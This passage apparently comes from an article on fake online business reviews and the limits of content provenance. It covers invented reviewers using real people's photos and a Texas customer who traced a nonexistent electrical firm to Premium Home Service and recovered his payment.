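None of this is provenance metadata, because reviewers type or paste text into a form, which leaves no manifest. Some of the invented reviewers had profile pictures of real people, including a professor in North Carolina. If one of those pictures had still carried a Content Credential, it would probably have identified the camera or software that made the portrait, not the company that misused it.

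One customer in Texas paid "Horton Electrical Service" to install an outlet in his garage, and nobody came. When he drove to Horton's address, he found a donut shop. He searched business records until he discovered that Premium Home Service was behind the name, and after more than 20 emails he got his money back.
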